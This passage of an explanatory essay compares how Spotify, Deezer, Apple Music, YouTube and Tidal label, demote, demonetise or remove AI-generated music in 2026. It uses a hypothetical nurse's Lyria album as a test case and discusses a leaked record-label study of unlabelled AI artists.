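Spotify's main new measure that spring dealt with impersonation. On 24 March, the day before Google released Lyria 3 Pro, Spotify introduced Artist Profile Protection, an optional feature that lets artists review releases before they appear on their profiles. It would have helped Ormella, but not Benedict Cork, another British singer in Chow's article. Someone put a clip of Cork's unfinished song through an AI generator, which added a second verse and a bridge, and released the result under a different artist's name. Chow does not name the generator.

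Spotify still had no plans in late April for a filter to hide AI music, according to Donaldson.

### The AI Persona policy

Spotify changed course on 11 August 2026. A year earlier, it had said that it "doesn't dictate how artists present their work", including whether they use a real name or a pseudonym, according to WGBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025). Now Spotify announced that listeners disliked finding out that an artist who seemed human was AI-generated, and that it would put a badge on such profiles from mid-September. The policy works like this:

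- **Who gets the badge.** Spotify looks at the name and pictures on a profile. It labels those that appear to represent "photorealistic AI-generated identities", beginning with artists whose audience is above a certain size. It has not published the size.
- **Self-disclosure.** Artists can declare an AI Persona themselves through Spotify for Artists, the company's service for managing profiles.
- **Review and appeal.** Spotify's review team can add the badge to other profiles. It notifies the artist, who can then disclose or appeal. Spotify also promised to let listeners report profiles.
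- **Recommendations.** By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of both algorithmic and editorial recommendations. People who follow AI Personas may still see their music.

The badge appears on the profile, in search results and next to tracks in playlists. A listener who taps it can see whether the artist disclosed the persona or Spotify identified it.

Artists have little reason to disclose, because those who do immediately lose recommendations and get only a more flattering explanation behind the badge, while those who don't keep their recommendations until Spotify notices. The policy therefore depends on the review team, and the audience threshold limits how many profiles the team has to check. Spotify says the badges will cover "the vast majority of artist profiles that users visit", but someone running thousands of small profiles could keep them all below the threshold.

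Spotify's AI Credits let artists state how they used AI in a song. Spotify receives tens of thousands of these credits a day, but comparing that number with Deezer's daily count of AI-generated uploads doesn't show how often artists disclose AI-generated songs. AI Credits also cover AI-assisted songs, and Spotify does not say how many are for tracks made entirely with a generator.

What Hi-Fi?'s *Spotify is finally doing something to combat AI music* pointed out that AI-generated music would continue to earn royalties under the policy. Spotify says that paying nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams helps keep money from AI-generated tracks. This minimum excludes the many songs with hardly any plays, but a bot that played a song three times a day would pass it within a year, with 1,095 streams.

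### A Lyria album under a real name

Suppose a nurse called Ruth Hale makes 12 songs with Lyria in the Gemini app. She types the prompts but doesn't sing on the recordings or edit them. A distributor accepts the album, and she releases it under her own name with an ordinary photograph of herself.

Hale's songs are fully AI-generated, but she gets no AI Persona badge because her public identity is genuine and Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made". The default exclusion from recommendations does not apply to her either, so if some of her friends play the album and also like a well-known folk singer, Discover Weekly may offer the album to the singer's other fans. Hale can add AI Credits, but Spotify does not require them.

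The opposite case is just as odd. If Hale wrote an album, sang it and played every instrument, but released it under an invented name with a photorealistic AI portrait, Spotify could give her the badge and stop recommending her, while still recommending a generated album by a real nurse.

Spotify has some reason to judge identities rather than recordings. It said it can clearly tell whether a profile represents a real person, while artists use AI in their music to very different degrees. The badge also addresses the deception that many listeners found most annoying, but it does not help those who want to avoid AI music altogether.

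When Lyria 3 came out in February, MusicRadar expected the SynthID watermark to make the model's songs fairly easy for Spotify to flag. Under the AI Persona policy, however, finding the watermark in Hale's songs would not get her a badge.

By 20 October Spotify had labelled thousands of profiles as AI Personas. It could still treat Hale's songs as spam, like the 50 million tracks it had stopped recommending. In a statement quoted by Stereogum, Spotify warned that AI detection "will only get harder as generative AI evolves", so it also looks for signs of abuse such as mass uploads and networks of spam playlists. One album of 12 songs shows few of these signs, but Spotify might act if Hale released 12 albums a week.

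### Services that judge the recording

Deezer would probably treat Hale's album differently if its detector recognised Lyria. Its software and editors don't recommend tracks that the detector identifies as fully AI-generated. By October 2026, Deezer had put AI labels on more than 14 million albums. Spotify had far fewer badges, numbering in the thousands, but they apply to profiles, each of which can have many albums.

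Exclusion also makes a song more likely to qualify for deletion under the rules Deezer announced in July, because a song it never recommends can easily go six months without a play. An uploader could prevent that with an occasional fake play, but fraud is the other reason for deletion.

It is unclear how far the deletions have gone. Background notes to the October announcement by Wendel still describe removing AI-generated music as a "potential future action" that needs careful consideration. This text probably dates from before July, since the notes contain other outdated statements.

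AI music excluded from recommendations can still appear in search results. Deezer therefore promised that by the end of 2026 it would add a setting to hide AI-generated tracks, albums and the related artists from a user's searches. On 5 December, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* (Boles, 2026) described the setting as already available.

Apple Music relies more on the companies that supply its music. In March 2026 it introduced "transparency tags" and said it would eventually require labels and distributors to disclose AI in new songs, according to Hiru News. PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* noted that this system has an obvious weakness because the people uploading AI-generated music have to declare it themselves. Apple has since developed its own detection tools and plans to add labels that read "Made With AI", according to Boles, who cited press accounts of an Apple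 email. If Apple checks suppliers' declarations against its detector's results, suppliers who lie will be more likely to get caught.

Tidal made the strictest major change. It had already stopped paying royalties for fully AI-generated music, and in November it announced that it would delete such tracks from 9 December and refuse new ones. It said these tracks made up 43% of all those delivered to it over 90 days. That is close to what Deezer reported in April, and it supports Deezer's count because it comes from a competitor. Qobuz, a smaller service, has also promised to remove any AI music it detects.

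### YouTube's rules for a company that also makes Lyria

YouTube announced its own rules on 4 December 2026. Waleed Diab, its head of recorded music business development, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that YouTube was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from payouts funded by YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. These tracks can still earn advertising money.

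YouTube has also reduced recommendations of low-quality AI music, and it labels songs on YouTube Music if AI played a significant part in making them. A new tool searches YouTube for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. When it finds one, the artist can leave it up or ask YouTube to remove it.

Diab told the Financial Times that "low-effort music" had been pulling money away from human artists (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). In the same interview, he said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far, and he would not say how much AI music YouTube had. Music executives had lobbied the company for months to make the change. YouTube therefore seems to have acted more from fear of future losses and pressure from its business partners than from large past losses.

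Google now sells a song generator but denies some of the songs people make with it a share of subscription money. In *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026), Diab said that using Lyria "to assist your music creativity" should not stop anyone from earning revenue or appearing in recommendations. Under these rules, Hale cannot earn subscription money from songs that came straight from Gemini, but a singer who records vocals over a backing track from Flow Music still can.

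YouTube has not explained how much human work makes a song "assisted", or how an artist can contest its decision. Boles expected uploaders to add a human vocal or a sampled instrument to qualify for payment. This would be tedious for someone with thousands of generated songs, unless they used software to add the same sample to all of them.

YouTube identifies fully AI-generated tracks using its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks, Constantin wrote, citing the Financial Times. The article does not name SynthID, the watermark Google puts in every Lyria song. But Google owns YouTube, so this is the best evidence yet that a streaming service checks music for Google's watermark. If YouTube does, it can recognise Lyria songs more reliably than songs from generators that don't use watermarks, so Google's own customers may find YouTube's rule the hardest to evade.

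The table shows how the announced rules would apply to Hale's unedited Lyria album.

| Service | Label | Recommendations | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | No badge, but Hale can add AI Credits | Possible, unless Spotify considers the songs slop or spam | Yes, for songs above the minimum number of streams |
| Deezer | Yes, if the detector recognises Lyria | None, if the detector recognises Lyria | Yes, except for fraudulent streams |
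| Apple Music | Depends mainly on the distributor | Apparently no special rule | Apparently no special rule |
| YouTube and YouTube Music | Yes, on YouTube Music | Fewer, if YouTube considers the songs low-quality | Advertising money only |
| Tidal, from 9 December | Not applicable | Tidal deletes the album if it detects it | None |

### Should services exclude AI music because of its origin?

In *The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*, Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) welcomed the tougher rules. He regards fully AI-generated music as an abomination and finding it in a playlist chosen by software as a "deeply violating experience".

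This is a stronger argument against recommending AI music than against allowing it on a service, because people who search for an AI artist have chosen to hear one, while Discover Weekly listeners rely on Spotify to choose for them. Many people seem to share at least part of Lee's objection. In Deezer's November survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music to them. Services could satisfy that wish by labeling the songs, without excluding them from recommendations.

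Services could instead judge whether a song is spam or of poor quality, regardless of how it was made. YouTube's approach to recommendations comes close to this, as did Spotify's position before August. Diab told Flynn that YouTube wanted to provide guardrails "while allowing potentially new things to grow". Chow gives the example of Telisha Jones, who created the AI singer Xania Monet as a musical avatar for herself. A rule based on whether a song is AI-generated would treat her work the same as a spammer's thousand AI piano tracks, and it would miss a spammer who uploads the same human recording hundreds of times.

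Judging only spam and quality also has practical advantages. A service does not have to decide how much AI is too much, and human musicians do not lose their audience when an AI detector makes a mistake.

Its weakness is in measuring quality. Services can hardly listen to every track, so they rely heavily on listening behaviour, which is how the AI songs got into Discover Weekly. A bland piano piece that nobody skips would pass. Better sound would not satisfy a listener like Lee, who objects that no person made the music.

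Both approaches would exclude songs uploaded for fraud, so they treat much AI-generated music the same way. They differ over a song like Hale's, which is fully AI-generated but not fraudulent, and which some people may enjoy. A switch like Deezer's would let Lee avoid the song without taking it away from people who like it. The service would still have to choose the default setting, which matters because many users never change it. Excluding such songs from recommendations by default seems reasonable, since people who want them can still search for them. Deleting them, as Tidal plans to, goes further than needed to address Lee's complaint about playlists.

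### The leaked study of unlabelled AI artists

All these rules depend on services recognising AI music, and a study leaked to The Guardian suggested in December 2026 that services often fail to do so. The study was produced by one of the three major record companies, which the newspaper did not name. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the study found AI-generated tracks with millions of plays and no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. They included songs by Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, two well-known AI artists. Sometimes one service had labelled a release that another had not.

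The services gave different explanations when The Guardian showed them examples:

- **Spotify** said it labels AI Personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans. Some of the artists in question were presenting themselves as human, and they still had no badge when the article appeared.
- **Apple Music** said it was asking the labels and distributors concerned to review the tracks and add the tags.
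- **YouTube** updated the particular tracks it had been shown.
- **Deezer**, which the study rated as the most consistent at labelling, said some uploaders use tools that remove the traces its detector looks for. It expected a future update to catch the songs.
- **Tidal** did not reply.

Spotify also told The Guardian that it does not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. This goes further than its published policy, which excludes AI Personas and low-quality tracks but not Hale's album. It also differs sharply from Spotify's neutral position in February.

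The record company competes with AI artists for the same royalties, so it has an interest in making the services look careless. It has not published the study, so outsiders can't tell how many artists it checked or how it chose them. Two famous omissions are not enough to show how many AI songs go unlabelled overall, but they are awkward for Spotify, which promised to start with profiles that have large audiences.

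In *Label the slop*, a Music Business Worldwide writer describes hearing a song by an act called Sunlashed in a British clothes shop and looking it up. Deezer had labelled the song as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music had not.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against training on unlicensed work, blamed the failures on services that rely too much on uploaders to disclose AI use. Deezer's reply shows that automatic detection has gaps too, because uploaders who conceal their AI use can also alter the audio to avoid detection. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, a former head of the trade body UK Music, rejected the idea that AI music was too difficult to police, citing the measures at Deezer, Tidal and YouTube. Those measures do show that services can act against songs they recognise as AI-generated. Sienna Rose should have been one of the easier cases, because she had millions of plays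 and was known to journalists.
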